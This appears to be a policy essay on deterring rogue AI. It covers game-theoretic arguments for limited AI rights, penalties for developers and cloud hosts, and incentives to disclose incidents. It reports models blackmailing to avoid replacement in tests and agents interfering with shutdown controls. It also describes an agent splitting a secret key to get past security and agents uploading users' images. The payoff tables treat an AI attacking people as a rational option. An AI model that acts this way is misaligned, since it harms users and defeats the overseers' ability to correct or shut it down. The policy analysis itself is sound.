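Offering an alternative worked better in at least one study. In 2025, Francesca Gomez repeated the blackmail scenario with ten models and gave them a way to object that triggered a guaranteed pause and an independent review. The blackmail rate fell from about 39 percent to about 1 percent. In deterrence terms, restraint became more valuable because the AI no longer had to choose between blackmail and replacement.

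All these scenarios were artificial, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026. More recent evidence comes from real work. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that a database in Vienna has recorded 30 incidents with AI agents since 2022, including interference with shutdown controls. It also describes an OpenAI agent that split a secret access key into pieces to get it past security controls. These reports give no sign that the agents feared punishment, but they suggest that agents can treat a control as one more obstacle, so denial has to withstand deliberate evasion.

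### The case for giving AI limited rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose making peace more valuable to an AI. They consider an AI that is roughly as capable as humans and might defeat them, but could not be sure of it. Under current law it would be its owner's property, and the owner could delete or retrain it as soon as a more obedient model was available. An AI that expects this has nothing more to lose, so they think harsher penalties would add little deterrence.

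They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma between people and AI:

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, attacking pays more. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000, although peace would have given them 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be deleted would be a fragile solution. Suppose the law makes people who exploit a peaceful AI leave it 1,500 of the 5,000 they gain. The AI then prefers to obey, because fighting would bring it only 1,000, and people keep 3,500. But if exploiting the AI were worth only 3,999, no transfer would work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and people would then keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. People would also be tempted to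 take the right back, since every improvement for the AI comes at their expense.

Contracts benefit both sides. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each exchange gives each side 3 points, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more from peace than the 5,000 points it would get from a successful attack. To make such bargains, an AI would need the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have.

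These rights would also make punishment possible, because a court could fine an AI that owned property or ban it from a market. Salib and Goldstein would use these penalties to enforce duties such as logging how the AI uses its compute. Mutual attack would still be a stable outcome, since neither side would want to be the only peaceful one. They therefore favour granting the rights before AI becomes dangerous, as a sacrifice that would signal that people intend to cooperate.

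### Objections to AI rights

An AI with property could buy weapons, political influence and more computers. Salib and Goldstein reply that this increases the danger only if the AI becomes so strong that it neither fears people nor gains from trading with them. They would forbid it to improve its own abilities without human oversight, and would not give it general rights to privacy or to copy itself. They argue that such an AI would probably attack if it had no rights. But if most AI systems would have stayed under control without rights, letting them own property adds a risk and brings little extra safety.

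People might also have nothing to sell to a more capable AI. Salib and Goldstein reply with the principle of comparative advantage, by which a busy lawyer may hire an accountant even if she is better at accounting herself. An AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, to free its chips for more valuable work. Salib and Goldstein concede that this fails if the scarce resource is energy, which people also need to live. The AI would then do better to take the energy for itself.

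Salib and Goldstein's calculation favors cooperation only if the AI expects many exchanges. They do not discount later gains, and write that doing so would generally just mean more exchanges. That holds only if the discount is very small. If each exchange had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last, an open-ended series would be worth only 3,000 on average, less than the 5,000 from attacking. Larger exchanges would help, but an escaped AI that governments are hunting has little reason to expect a long partnership.

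Writers disagree about how much control people should keep over an AI. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and the compute it needs to exist. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people could still switch off an AI with rights, because the law already balances people's rights against each other and sets procedures for limiting them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that taking an AI offline for a while need not harm it permanently. This makes a quick suspension followed by a hearing easier to justify for an AI than for a person. Such a suspension would be much harder to arrange if the AI had an absolute right to its servers.

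Salib and Goldstein treat humanity as one player and AI as another. They suggest that AI copies with the same goal would act together, which may well be true, but governments often do not. Contract rights in American courts would not protect an AI's server in a country that deletes every copy it finds. One copy's promise might also not bind the others, and *Against Coercion* leaves open how the law should count AI systems that can be copied.

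Rewarding an AI that has already attacked could encourage others, as Trager and Zagorcheva warn about concessions to terrorists. An offer to an escaped AI should therefore be worth less than what it would have received by staying within the rules. For example, a government could promise to store the AI's weights instead of deleting them if every copy stopped. In November 2025, Anthropic made a related promise to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly because models had tried to avoid shutdown in tests.

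### Penalties for developers

Developers can lose money and reputation, and their executives can be jailed, so ordinary deterrence can work on them. It is most useful when an AI has a known owner, and it might also prevent the carelessness that lets a copy escape.

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million, and a company that omits it has a 5 percent chance of being fined. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so the expected fine for one violation is at most $50,000. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue for makers of general-purpose models. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion and the expected fine is up to $60 million, enough to make the safeguard worth buying. Compensation claims by victims would add to the cost of omitting it.

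Pressure for tougher measures grew in 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine a company for defying a shutdown order, but not for letting an AI escape. Mawson reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in calling on Congress to regulate large AI models. Arthur Goldstuck, a South African technology analyst quoted by Mawson, thinks that only serious consequences "like jail time" will work, but his view leaves open whom a court would jail.

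American accounting law partly avoids the problem of finding one person with criminal intent. Since 2002, executives have had to certify their company's financial reports, and those who wilfully certify a false one can face up to 20 years in prison. Lawmakers could make AI executives certify that their companies' AI containment measures had passed specified tests. Prosecutors would have to prove that an executive lied about the tests, which is easier than proving who caused an escape. An executive who reported the tests honestly would not go to prison if the safeguards later failed.

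### Penalties for cloud hosts and states

Cloud companies are in some ways like the financiers of terrorism. A rogue AI needs their services, but its rent is a tiny part of their income, so even a modest expected penalty should outweigh what they earn from it. Governments can impose large penalties, as they have on banks. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion for failing to stop money laundering.

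Because a host may not know that its customer is a rogue AI, the penalty should apply only after an official warning. American copyright law similarly protects hosts that promptly remove material after a complaint. Hosts have often removed lawful material because keeping it was riskier, so a rule for servers should also penalize false warnings. Governments could use their existing sanctions lists against companies that knowingly shelter an AI.

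Davis and Jenkins proposed a much harsher threat to states. They wanted Washington to announce that it would use its full force against any government that even tolerated terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and that it would accept weaker evidence of guilt. The 2003 invasion of Iraq showed the danger of this approach, because the American government justified it largely by claims about Iraqi weapons that proved false. Evidence that a government is sheltering a rogue AI might be weaker still, because its officials may not know the AI is there.

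Nobody could plausibly threaten to invade the United States or China, the states that matter most, over a data center. Both would probably respond more to the fear that an AI they tolerated would later attack them.

### When penalties discourage disclosure

A company that finds evidence of an intrusion in its logs must decide whether to report it. Suppose reporting would always bring a $100 million penalty, and outsiders would discover an unreported intrusion only 20 percent of the time. Hiding it is then cheaper on average unless the penalty for concealment is more than $500 million. If lawmakers reduce the penalty for a prompt report to $20 million, a concealment penalty of just over $100 million would make reporting the cheaper choice.

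People who hide an incident can be prosecuted. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 and concealed the theft from regulators. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstruction and of concealing a crime, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. Engineers at an AI company might report incidents sooner if they knew they could be held personally liable for concealing them.

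Since 1993 the US Justice Department has given immunity to the first company that reports a cartel, if it meets certain conditions, and applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. Developers and cloud hosts could be in a similar position when both have evidence of an AI's escape. If only the first to report received a large reduction in its penalty, each would have reason to report before the other did. This would work less well when one company has all the evidence.

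Penalties can also discourage a company from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs, and Mawson reports that the company has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. A company that expects a fine for every such discovery may keep fewer logs or review them less often. Regulators would therefore need to require both logs and reviews, and have independent auditors check a sample.
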